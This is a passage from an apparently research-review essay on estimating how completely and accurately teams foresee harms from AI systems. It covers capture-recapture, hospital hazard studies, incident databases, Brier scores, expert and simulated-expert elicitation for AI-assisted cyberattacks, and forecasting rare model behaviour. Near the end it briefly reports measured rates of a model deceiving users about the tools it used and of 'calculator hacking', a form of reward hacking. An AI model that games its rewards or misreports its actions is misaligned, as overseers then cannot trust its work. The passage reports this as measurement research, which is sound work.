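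The hit rate still helps anyone who has to read the scenarios, because it shows what share of them concern real problems. It varied enormously between models and barely correlated with the variety of a model's vocabulary or the complexity of its sentences, so a reader can't tell which model forecasts better by how well it writes.

Morozumi and Hayashi attribute the differences to how the models reason. They argue that the best ones first break the system down into its people, data flows and components, and then look for risks in each. But they had reasoning logs for only eight models and inferred the approach of the other 15 from the scenarios, which they acknowledge may be circular.

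The ranking is based on one rater's scores for one small system. When the rater scored a sample again three months later, the two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly, so the scoring was consistent, but it could still be biased. Some of the rubric's boundaries also look arbitrary. The rubric rejects an intruder on the developer's home Wi-Fi as a general IT risk, yet the paper praises a scenario about malware on the developer's home computer for how well it fits the system.

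The rubric may also wrongly exclude some indirect harms. It excludes a scenario in which the system's explanations are so generic that participants don't trust the pairings, because it classes this as a general quality problem. But the scenario describes how people respond to an output, which is where many indirect harms begin. All 23 models are also well behind the current best, so their ranking is of little use for choosing a model today.

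### Comparing independent lists

Before a product has any incidents, a team can estimate what share of harms it has foreseen by having two groups list harms separately and counting how many appear on both lists. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. If a tenth of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

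For two lists with *n₁* and *n₂* harms, of which *m* appear on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one group lists 40 harms, another lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second group found 12 of the first group's 40 harms, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all harms, there are 100 in total (40 × 30 ÷ 12). Together the groups found 58 different harms (40 + 30 − 12), so they found 58% of the total and missed about 42.

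This calculation assumes that the groups work independently and that every harm is equally easy to find, and neither is likely. If there are another 50 harms that neither group could have thought of, the lists stay the same and the formula still gives 100, but the true total is 150 and coverage is 39%.

The estimate is too low even when every harm has some chance of being found. Suppose there are 100 harms, and each group has an 80% chance of listing each of the 50 obvious ones and a 10% chance of listing each of the 50 obscure ones. Each group would then list about 45 harms, with 32 or 33 in common, almost all of them obvious. The formula gives a total of about 62, so the groups would believe they had found over 90% of the harms. They would actually have found about 58%, and nearly all the missing ones would be obscure. Indirect harms are probably overrepresented among the obscure ones,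 so this error matters most for the harms that are hardest to foresee.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If two groups deliberately search different areas, such as privacy and employment, their lists will overlap little even if each is thorough. Far-fetched entries also raise the estimate because they rarely appear on both lists. If each group in the first example had added 20 far-fetched harms of its own, the formula would give 250 (60 × 50 ÷ 12). The formula estimates how many entries people like these might write down, and some of those entries may describe harms that could never happen.

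### Two teams in one clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tested two hazard analysis methods in a London service where pharmacists look after patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. Each method had its own team of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One team used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours, including lunch. The other spent two hours on SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, in which a facilitator goes through a process and asks what would happen if each step went wrong. Both teams had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

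| | SWIFT | FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

(The numbers of matches differ slightly because one team sometimes split a risk that the other had listed as one.)

More than half of the risks on the FMEA list were missing from the SWIFT list, and vice versa. The overlap was no greater for serious risks. The FMEA team gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue, including staff recording the wrong dose, and none of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list.

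Potts and colleagues estimated that there were 190 risks, counting each partial match as half and using a version of the formula adjusted for small numbers. Together, the two teams had listed about 110, or 58%. But the estimate depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. The simple formula gives about 266 risks if only full matches count and about 151 if partial matches count as full ones, so the same lists could cover anywhere from 44% to 69% of the risks. The two researchers who did the matching agreed only moderately at first, and they added the partial-match category to deal with doubtful cases.

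Potts and colleagues could also check what both teams had missed, because the service had already investigated past incidents, interviewed staff and kept minutes of its governance meetings. These sources pointed to communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as one of the main dangers, which both teams had largely overlooked. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood samples.

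The diagram was the main cause. It covered only the tasks the service controlled, so it left out the points where patients pass between organisations. The choice of diagram limited what either team could find, much as instructions limit what red-teamers find. The omission also makes the count of 190 an underestimate of the service's risks, unless duplicates and far-fetched entries offset it.

Nine of the ten participants said afterwards that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. A team's satisfaction with its workshop is evidently a poor guide to how many of the hazards it found.

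With one team per method, the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. The six-hour workshop listed only 11 more risks than the two-hour one, so for coverage alone, several short workshops with different people may be better than one long one. Each workshop should also start from a different diagram. For the performance reviews, one team might use a diagram that ends when the manager signs, and another might use a diagram that begins with the promotion panel and works backwards.

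### Waiting for new ideas to stop

A team can also keep collecting harms and track how often a new kind appears. The chance that the next entry will be a new kind is roughly the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once divided by the number of entries so far, a rule developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If 30 kinds have appeared only once in 200 entries, about 15% of further entries should be new kinds, and it is worth continuing. If only two kinds have appeared once, the chance is about 1%.

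But this shows only that a particular source has stopped yielding new ideas. Documentation of AI models is an extreme example. Developers who share a model on the website Hugging Face can publish a model card, a page that describes the model and its risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 460,000 of these cards. Only 64,116 had a section related to risk, and most of those sections still contained the blank template. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks, which the researchers reduced to 2,863 different risks, about one for every 13 mentions.

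In the cards, 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others. This copying was the main reason that anyone reading the cards in order would soon find almost nothing new. A reader might take the lack of new ideas as evidence that developers had covered the subject, but the cards still contained little about fraud.

The answer also depends on the level of detail. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* sorted 499 reported incidents into 41 kinds of harm, and only one of these, "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the earlier literature it reviewed. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submissions. This indirect harm builds up from many small uses, and earlier researchers had considered only its long-term effects on human creativity.

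Only one of the 41 kinds of harm was new, which suggests that earlier research covered the broad categories very well. But the method partly explains this result, because the researchers started with categories from earlier work and added a new one only when none fitted. Broad categories also give little warning of specific harms. A company may know that AI can discriminate without foreseeing that an assistant may describe one employee as a leader and another as a helper.

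Individual frameworks cover much less than the literature as a whole. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes an MIT database of 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The database sorts these risks into 24 areas. The average framework covers only eight of them, with a range from one to 20. A company that checks its product against a single framework will therefore probably miss most of the areas that other researchers have identified.

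The documents tend to have the same gaps. More than three-quarters discuss failures of AI systems, and as many discuss socioeconomic or environmental harm, but only 7% cover risks from several AI agents interacting. Because frameworks overlap on popular topics, capture-recapture can underestimate the total number of risk areas. If two frameworks each covered eight areas and had five in common, the formula would estimate a total of about 13, although the repository already has 24.

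The repository works well as a checklist, but it doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is. Its size also doesn't measure how much researchers know. Different authors often list the same risk, so the total will keep growing as long as people publish frameworks. The repository had 967 risks when it drew on 43 frameworks, and each new framework since then has added about 24 on average.

### What experts list and what makes the news

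Rao and colleagues compared the developers' model cards with two other sources: the MIT repository, as it stood with 967 risks, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They sorted all three into the same seven categories. The last row of this table combines two of them, and the researchers' figure in it is what the other five leave over:

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
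|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Bias, toxic content and system failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. They regard researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm as forward-looking, because such harm takes longer to appear and is harder to trace.

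But the shares can't show which harms the experts missed, because a list of risks usually names each kind of harm once or a few times, while a database counts every event. Suppose a developer lists 25 risks and the only malicious use among them is fraud with fake videos, so malicious use makes up 4% of the list. If 22 of the next 100 incidents are frauds of this kind, the developer foresaw all 22. Another developer could devote 22% of a list to malicious use and foresee none of these frauds, because those entries cover only biological weapons.

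The shares in each column also add up to 100%, so researchers who add ten entries about jobs lower their share for malicious use even though their entries on malicious use haven't changed. Measuring coverage would require checking each incident to see whether any entry had described it, as the hospital studies did.

The counting method creates further problems. The developers' column includes duplicates, so a sentence that thousands of people copied counts thousands of times. Also, people categorised the repository's risks, while GPT-4o categorised the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it labelled 32 of the 967 risks as malicious use when people had put them in other categories. A similar tendency could explain some of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents. The gap between developers and incidents is too large to dismiss this way, though many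 people who upload models to Hugging Face have little influence over how others use them.

The entries are better evidence of poor foresight than the percentages. One model card for a video generator lists as a risk that it "outputs realistic faces". In one incident, criminals used fake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. It is hard to say whether the developer foresaw this, because the entry mentions a capability that the fraud depends on but not who might use it, against whom, or how. Rao and colleagues sensibly recommend that every description of a risk at least state the situation in which the harm might occur.

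### Harms that never become incidents

Comparisons with incident databases can cover only harms that somebody has noticed and reported. The AI Incident Database relies on media reports that volunteers submit and editors review. Journalists need an event to write about, and a slow harm may not have one. For example, a profession loses a skill gradually, and researchers may need years of data to show the loss.

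*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* used the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, the collection behind RiskLens. Both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition also describes it as sudden, so the paper warns that harms which accumulate are unlikely to appear. It also says the databases probably contain too many sensational cases, such as deepfakes, and too few problems that companies find during their own testing and have no duty to publish. People who secretly use AI at work also have a reason to keep quiet when it goes wrong.

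These biases affect which causes of harm look common. Malicious use caused 198 of the paper's 499 incidents, more than any other cause. Only 23 involved what the paper calls improper use, where someone relies on AI for professional work without checking the result properly. A lawyer who cites invented cases gets into the news because a judge notices. Most workplaces have no equivalent check, so the true proportion of harm from careless but well-meaning use is probably much higher.

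Most of the harm in these incidents fell on people who hadn't used the system, which supports looking beyond the user. But many of the cases were impersonations and scams, in which the user meant to hurt someone, so we can learn little from them about third parties harmed by accident by a well-meaning user.

The mix of incidents also changes with the technology. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harm fell on the person using the system and most of it was not malicious. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* attributes the difference to generative AI. If this is right, a method that would have foreseen most of the incidents of 2020 might foresee a much smaller share of those of 2026.

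In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected about 53,000 Reddit posts and comments about seven chatbots and had GPT-4.1-mini extract the problems people described. On average, 61.3% of a chatbot's reported problems concerned validity and reliability, such as false or inconsistent answers. Such problems rarely make the news, which is presumably why they make up a much larger share of the Reddit reports than of the incident databases.

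The posts also included indirect harms that a database of sudden events would be unlikely to contain. One person with ADHD noticed that chatbots never questioned their belief that they couldn't do something, and only helped them work around it. Another person said that ChatGPT helped people justify bad behaviour and blame everyone else. A student who had worked honestly saw others use AI to get the same grade with no effort, and began to want to do the same. That harm came from other people's use of AI, and no single chatbot answer would have revealed it.

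The main limitation of Reddit posts is that users can report only the problems they have noticed. Reddit users are also not typical of the public, and people post about what annoys them. The analysis also sorted every problem under one of seven qualities of a trustworthy system, such as being secure or explainable, which makes it easy to count wrong answers but not people harmed indirectly.

Neither source would include the lost promotion. If a team had predicted this harm and then compared its list with an incident database, the prediction would count as wrong. Teams that judge their methods by such matches may gradually stop listing slow and hidden harms, even when those predictions are correct.

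## Are the likelihoods attached to foreseen harms accurate?

Estimating the likelihood of each harm helps a team decide which ones to work on first. The team can in principle check these forecasts against what later happens, but almost nobody has done this for indirect harms. Researchers have instead studied how people misjudge probabilities, how closely language models agree with human experts, and how well developers can predict their own models' behaviour.

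### How to score a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and checking it takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave ten independent harms a 20% chance each, there would be an 11% chance that none of them happened (0.8^10).

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts separate the harms that will happen from those that won't:

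Brier score = average of (p − o)²

For each harm, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Suppose three teams made forecasts for the same ten harms, and two of the harms happened:

| Team | Forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for every harm | (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
| B | 80% for the two that happened, 5% for the other eight | (2 × 0.04 + 8 × 0.0025) ÷ 10 | 0.01 |
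| C | 50% for every harm | (10 × 0.25) ÷ 10 | 0.25 |

Teams A and B each expected two harms in total, and two occurred. Team B rated those two as the most likely, but team A's forecasts gave no reason to work on one harm before another. Team C would have scored 0.25 whichever harms occurred.

### A harm path in numbers

A team can estimate the chance of an indirect harm by breaking the harm path into steps and multiplying their probabilities. For the lost promotion, with invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

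| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's notes describe comparable work in different terms. | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The assistant turns the difference in wording into a difference in role. | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| The manager signs the review without correcting it. | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| A promotion panel compares the employee with the better-described colleague. | 0.2 | 0.012 |
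| The panel passes over the employee because of the difference. | 0.1 | 0.0012 |

A manager writing one review could reasonably ignore a 0.12% chance that the employee will lose a promotion. But if managers used the assistant for a million such reviews, about 1,200 employees would lose one.

Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. Suppose the team took the 0.4 in the third row from a survey of how often managers sign drafts unchanged. Managers whose own notes contain the contrast may find nothing to correct, so they might sign 80% of drafts unchanged, which would make the answer 2,400 cases instead of 1,200. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the same rule to cyberattacks by asking experts how likely an attacker is to complete each step after completing the previous one.

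Forecasters can estimate the probability of a harm that takes several steps by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, but each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. People often forget this, and the result is usually too low when the steps tend to occur together. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which collected forecasts for a chain of claims about dangerous AI, included a question about this problem, sometimes called the multi-stage fallacy.

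Small errors also multiply. If all five estimates in the table were too low by a factor of 1.5, the true number of cases would be about 9,100, and if all five were too high by that factor, it would be about 160. The table covers only one way an employee could lose a promotion. There are others, for example if the assistant wrote a confident review of a colleague from thin notes, and each needs its own calculation.

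### Why nobody can score "medium likelihood"

With the numbers above, the lost promotion has a low likelihood for any one review. If a company produces 500 such reviews a year and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one lost promotion is about 45% (1 − 0.9988^500), which most people would call medium. Across a million reviews, at least one is practically certain. "Low", "medium" and "high" are therefore all correct for the same harm, and no outcome could show that any of them was wrong.

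People can score a forecast only if it specifies a population, a period and a recognisable event. For example, a team could predict that at least one of the 500 employees whom the assistant reviews in 2027 will lose a promotion as a result. Adding percentages to likelihood labels, as SafetyAnalyst does, isn't enough if nobody says whether the percentage applies to one answer or to a year of use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk non-profit SaferAI, raises a similar objection to words like "significantly". A prediction that damage will grow tenfold can be shown to be wrong, which gives forecasters a reason to revise their model.

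Some forecasts of catastrophic harm already attach a probability to a defined event. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives 2028 as the year of the forecasts.

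Even so, researchers will learn little from one year about which forecast was better. If no such epidemic happens in 2028, a forecast of 0.3% will have a Brier score of 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% will have a score of 0.000225, both nearly perfect. The lost promotion is easier to score, because even a rare harm gives researchers plenty of cases to count if it happens 1,200 times in a million reviews, though those cases are hard to recognise.

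### How people misjudge probabilities

Imagining an event makes it seem more likely. John Carroll tested this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Before the 1976 American presidential election, some participants imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Participants tended to think the result they had imagined was more likely. Scenario writing requires the same kind of imagining, so a team that has spent an afternoon writing a story about a harm may well overestimate the probability of that harm.

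Detail can have a similar effect. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters and planners at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The estimates averaged 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second. But the second event cannot be more probable than the first, because every case of the second is also a case of the first. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made the story more convincing even though the extra condition made it less probable. Each step that a team adds to a harm path can likewise make the harm seem more likely while making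 the path less probable.

People also overlook causes they haven't been shown. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave participants a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. This group should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", which now included those failures, but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

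Imagining a harm and describing it in detail therefore both raise a team's estimate of its likelihood, while leaving harms off the list lowers the estimate for those harms. Forgetting to judge each step's likelihood given that the earlier steps have happened can also lower the estimate for a listed harm. Halving every estimate wouldn't correct all these errors, because some estimates are already too low.

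These experiments concerned elections, diplomacy and cars, so the size of the errors may differ for AI harms, but the direction of each error suggests some precautions that take little effort. Someone who didn't write a scenario should estimate its probability. The team should first estimate the probability of the broad event, such as an employee losing a promotion unfairly because of a review, since no single path to it can be more likely than the event itself. It should also reserve a realistic share of the probability for causes it hasn't thought of. In both hospital studies of FMEA, more than a third of the reported incidents were missing from the lists, so 5% for "other causes" would probably be far too little.

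### Experts and language models on the same questions

SaferAI has tried to quantify the steps of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe its initial pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They then showed the experts a task from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and asked them to estimate the group's chance of success if this was the hardest task its language model could solve.

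The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. But the experts disagreed widely, only seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Even cybersecurity specialists misread a question about one step of an attack, so people would probably misread a vague question about what happens after a performance review more often.

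Murray, Quarks and colleagues built models of nine kinds of attack. For one, a ransomware attack on a small business, nine experts made estimates alone, discussed them and revised them. Each expert made up to 50 estimates, covering up to ten quantities and probabilities at five levels of AI ability. For the other attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates while playing five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They compared Claude's estimates with the human experts' on the ransomware attack.

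Murray and colleagues found that the model's estimates of the probability of completing a step were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. Combined, these differences meant that the experts' estimate of how much AI would increase total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

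The close agreement between the experts and the model on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because they had limited room to disagree. A probability can't exceed 1, and both started from the same baseline figures. Estimating a quantity is a harder test, since it has no upper limit.

The model's five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the real experts did. The agreement may have been justified, or the five personas may have lacked variety because the same model generated them all. For the most capable AI, the human experts gave a much higher probability to extreme losses, while the model's uncertainty stayed about the same. A team that relied on the simulated experts could easily become overconfident about the cases it understands least.

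Some of the model's answers contradicted each other. It sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, even though the model had been told that this AI could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts had lapses too. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

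### Agreement is not accuracy

Nobody knows the true values in the ransomware study. If the experts and the model had read the same news and security reports, they could have agreed closely on a wrong answer. In their account of the method, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that comparing independent estimates can't rule out that both are wrong. They hope to register predictions before future experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers.

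Their method also covers only some of the harms an assistant can cause. It assumes that somebody wants to do damage, that the attack has distinct steps, and that researchers can measure the result, in this case in dollars. SaferAI does not claim that the method works for bias, disruption of the labour market, or other diffuse harms that cascade over time. The performance reviews have distinct steps but no attacker, and usually nobody would record the loss.

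People also disagree about whether breaking a risk into steps makes the total more accurate. A critic commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of this work, argued that asking experts to estimate the total damage directly would be better. Experts could then allow for effects that a fixed chain of steps leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and heavy losses leading companies to improve their defences.

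SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may imagine different scenarios when asked broad ones. It cited older research in favour of narrow questions but admitted it hadn't compared the two approaches. For the performance reviews, asking both kinds of question would take little effort. If the step-by-step estimate was 1,200 cases in a million and a panel member's direct estimate was 20,000, the team would know it had left out a path or misjudged a step.

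*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop for researchers in this field, says that useful estimates require people who know both the area of harm and AI development, and that such people are rare. Workshop participants considered simulated experts a possible supplement or replacement. The report's description of SaferAI's earlier simulated estimates as "directionally plausible" is fair and modest.

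### Testing simulated experts on known answers

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) came closer to testing accuracy in *Scalable Delphi* by asking simulated experts about results that other researchers had already measured. For three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one AI system's success rate, showed a panel of five simulated experts the other systems' rates, and asked the panel to estimate the missing one.

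The estimates from the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. The panels' estimates were little better than noise when the names of systems and benchmarks were removed.

The panels' uncertainty estimates were much worse. Each simulated expert gave a range of plausible values, but the true value fell inside that range only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated. A team that uses a model's estimates should therefore widen the ranges considerably or first test the model on similar questions with known answers.

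The missing success rate was also easier to estimate than the likelihood of an indirect harm, because the simulated experts saw up to 29 closely related results. They would have no comparable results for how often promotion panels act on a difference in wording, because nobody has measured this at similar companies.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, which Fritz had helped to write. In one task, the simulated experts consistently differed from the human ones. The simulated experts' explanations showed the researchers that the question was unclear about which earlier events to take for granted. With clearer instructions, the estimates became consistent. People may disagree about a harm path because they take different steps for granted, which is a practical reason to ask for written explanations along with the numbers.

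### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer can measure the likelihood of one step in a harm path, the assistant's own behaviour, instead of asking people for opinions. But a test can miss rare behaviour, as red-teaming can. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use a small test to estimate how likely such behaviour is.

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same request, so the researchers measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the response shows the behaviour in question. One request might produce the behaviour once in ten thousand tries and another once in a hundred. Even if no response in the test was harmful, these probabilities show how likely a harmful one was.

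The method then works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every request in the test.
2. Take the ten highest.
3. Fit a line that relates how high a probability is to how rare it is among the requests.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

The line is straight only after a transformation. If *Q* is the highest elicitation probability expected among *n* requests, then −ln *Q* falls by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, if *Q* is 0.0001 for 100 requests and 0.001 for 1,000, −ln *Q* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or to 75% of its earlier value. If the pattern continues, *Q* will be about 0.006 for 10,000 requests and 0.02 for 100,000.

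The developer can also combine the probabilities for all the requests to get the chance of at least one harmful response, as with repeated red-teaming attempts. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is about 86%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been off by much more. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution.

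In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes much less computation than collecting many full responses. In a smaller test that used full responses, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any request would elicit the behaviour in more than half of its responses.

Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts to at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, and drew both sets from the same source. They did not test what happens when users start asking for different things, which is common after a release. They suggest using requests from past users or from a small trial to keep the test realistic.

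The method suits harms that a single bad response can cause. For the performance reviews, the worst request among a million matters less than the average, because the 1,200 lost promotions come from many ordinary requests. A developer could estimate that average from a few thousand realistic pairs of notes, without extrapolation. This measurement would replace the guess of 0.3 in the second row of the harm path, but the other four rows would still be guesses.

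### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared its forecasts with how a model behaved after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next response. Their forecast was the share of these responses that had a particular problem. After the release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

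The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about which tools it had used, and were fixed before the results were examined. Over three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a problem became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

Predicting that each problem's rate would stay the same as in the previous model did about as well overall as OpenAI's method. OpenAI's method gave better forecasts for 11 of the 20 problems in GPT-5.4, but was no better on average. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it gave better forecasts for 8 of 11 problems. A company most needs to know about these cases, but it can identify them only afterwards.

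OpenAI's largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training rewards it. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, such as how the model's tools worked. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation. Williams and colleagues say that errors as large as 21-fold limit how much anyone should rely on the method for now.

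This is the best test so far of stated rates against real use, and other developers could copy its design. But a model graded only the assistant's final response in each conversation, so the rates measure misbehaviour, not harm. The data also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, which probably excludes many managers who use an assistant to write reviews.

No published study appears to have collected probability estimates for indirect harms and later compared them with what happened to the people affected, so the accuracy of these estimates is unknown. Writing "0.12% per review" instead of "low" makes a team's assumptions easier to criticise, but the team has no track record to show that the number is right.

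## How can implausible harms be told apart from neglected ones?

Far-fetched harms and neglected ones can look alike on a list. For example, "newcomers go untrained" and "the assistant starts a feud between two departments" are both short, odd and missing from incident databases, so a hurried reviewer would probably delete both. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to ask what exactly is wrong with each entry.

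### Five faults in a proposed harm

A proposed harm can fail in five ways. The examples are invented and concern the assistant that writes performance reviews.

| Fault | Example | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| It makes no sense. | "The employee is a false negative of the paragraph." | Can anyone restate it in their own words? |
| It harms nobody. | The reviews are slightly longer than last year's. | Who is worse off, and how? |
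| A step in its path fails. | The assistant emails every review to the whole team, although it has no access to email. | What has to happen first, and can it? |
| It is too rare to matter, even at scale. | Two teammates share a full name and a job title, the assistant swaps their reviews, and nobody notices. | How many cases would a year of use produce? |
| It would happen equally without the assistant. | An employee is upset by a poor rating that the manager had already decided on. | How often does it happen now? |

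A careful reader can tell from the entry alone whether it makes no sense or describes something harmless. Finding a broken step in how the harm is supposed to happen requires someone who knows the product and the workplace. Judging whether the harm is rare requires an estimate of how often it would happen, and comparing outcomes with and without the assistant requires data.

Whether a harm is too rare to plan for depends on how severe it is. If each review had a one in 100 million chance of being swapped, a million reviews a year would produce one undeserved promotion a century, which nobody needs to plan for. A harm that could kill thousands of people would deserve attention at the same odds.

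Some faults are also temporary. The email harm becomes possible once the company connects the assistant to its mail system, but the nonsensical entry will still make no sense. A reviewer who writes only "implausible" beside both entries doesn't record this difference.

A neglected harm has none of the five faults. The team left it out because it was dull or slow to develop, or because nobody present knew how it could happen.

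### What plausibility ratings measure

Most studies ask raters for a single plausibility score, which covers only some of these faults. For example, the 7% of entries rejected in the AHA! study mostly made no sense, so that figure doesn't show how many of the remaining entries described harms that were too rare or would have happened anyway.

An early study used separate ratings. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, gave four models 514 descriptions of AI technologies taken from news articles and had each model write one negative impact per description. GPT-4 and the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct worked from a prompt. GPT-3 and Mistral-7B had extra training on harms reported by 266 news outlets. These are the shares of texts that met each standard. Every row after the first leaves out texts that did not describe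 a negative impact:

| | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, trained on news | Mistral-7B, trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a negative impact | 100% | 100% | 85.4% | 90.9% |
| Coherence: a complete sentence | 100% | 93.0% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Granularity: enough detail | 20.8% | 37.5% | 13.0% | 16.9% |
| Very relevant to the stakeholders | 94.0% | 80.9% | 85.6% | 93.4% |
| Very relevant to what the technology does | 75.3% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
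| Very plausible | 99.4% | 98.1% | 91.3% | 95.7% |

Allaham and Diakopoulos conclude that the small Mistral model trained on news was roughly as good as GPT-4. But it produced a very plausible negative impact for only 87% of all 514 descriptions, compared with 99.4% for GPT-4, because nearly a tenth of its texts didn't describe negative impacts.

None of the impacts the four models suggested received the lowest rating, "not plausible", so the ratings can't help a team shorten its list. Even the suggestion that someone could use Neuralink's brain implants for mind control was rated "somewhat plausible".

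The news-trained models covered a wider range of harms. For driverless cars, GPT-4 wrote about drivers losing their jobs, while the news-trained Mistral wrote about accidents. GPT-4 wrote nothing about the safety of autonomous systems for any description. Only six of the 514 impacts in the news sample concerned this kind of harm, so the gap is based on few cases, and all four models are now several generations old. The comparison still shows that a list of harms can score almost perfectly for plausibility and leave out accidents.

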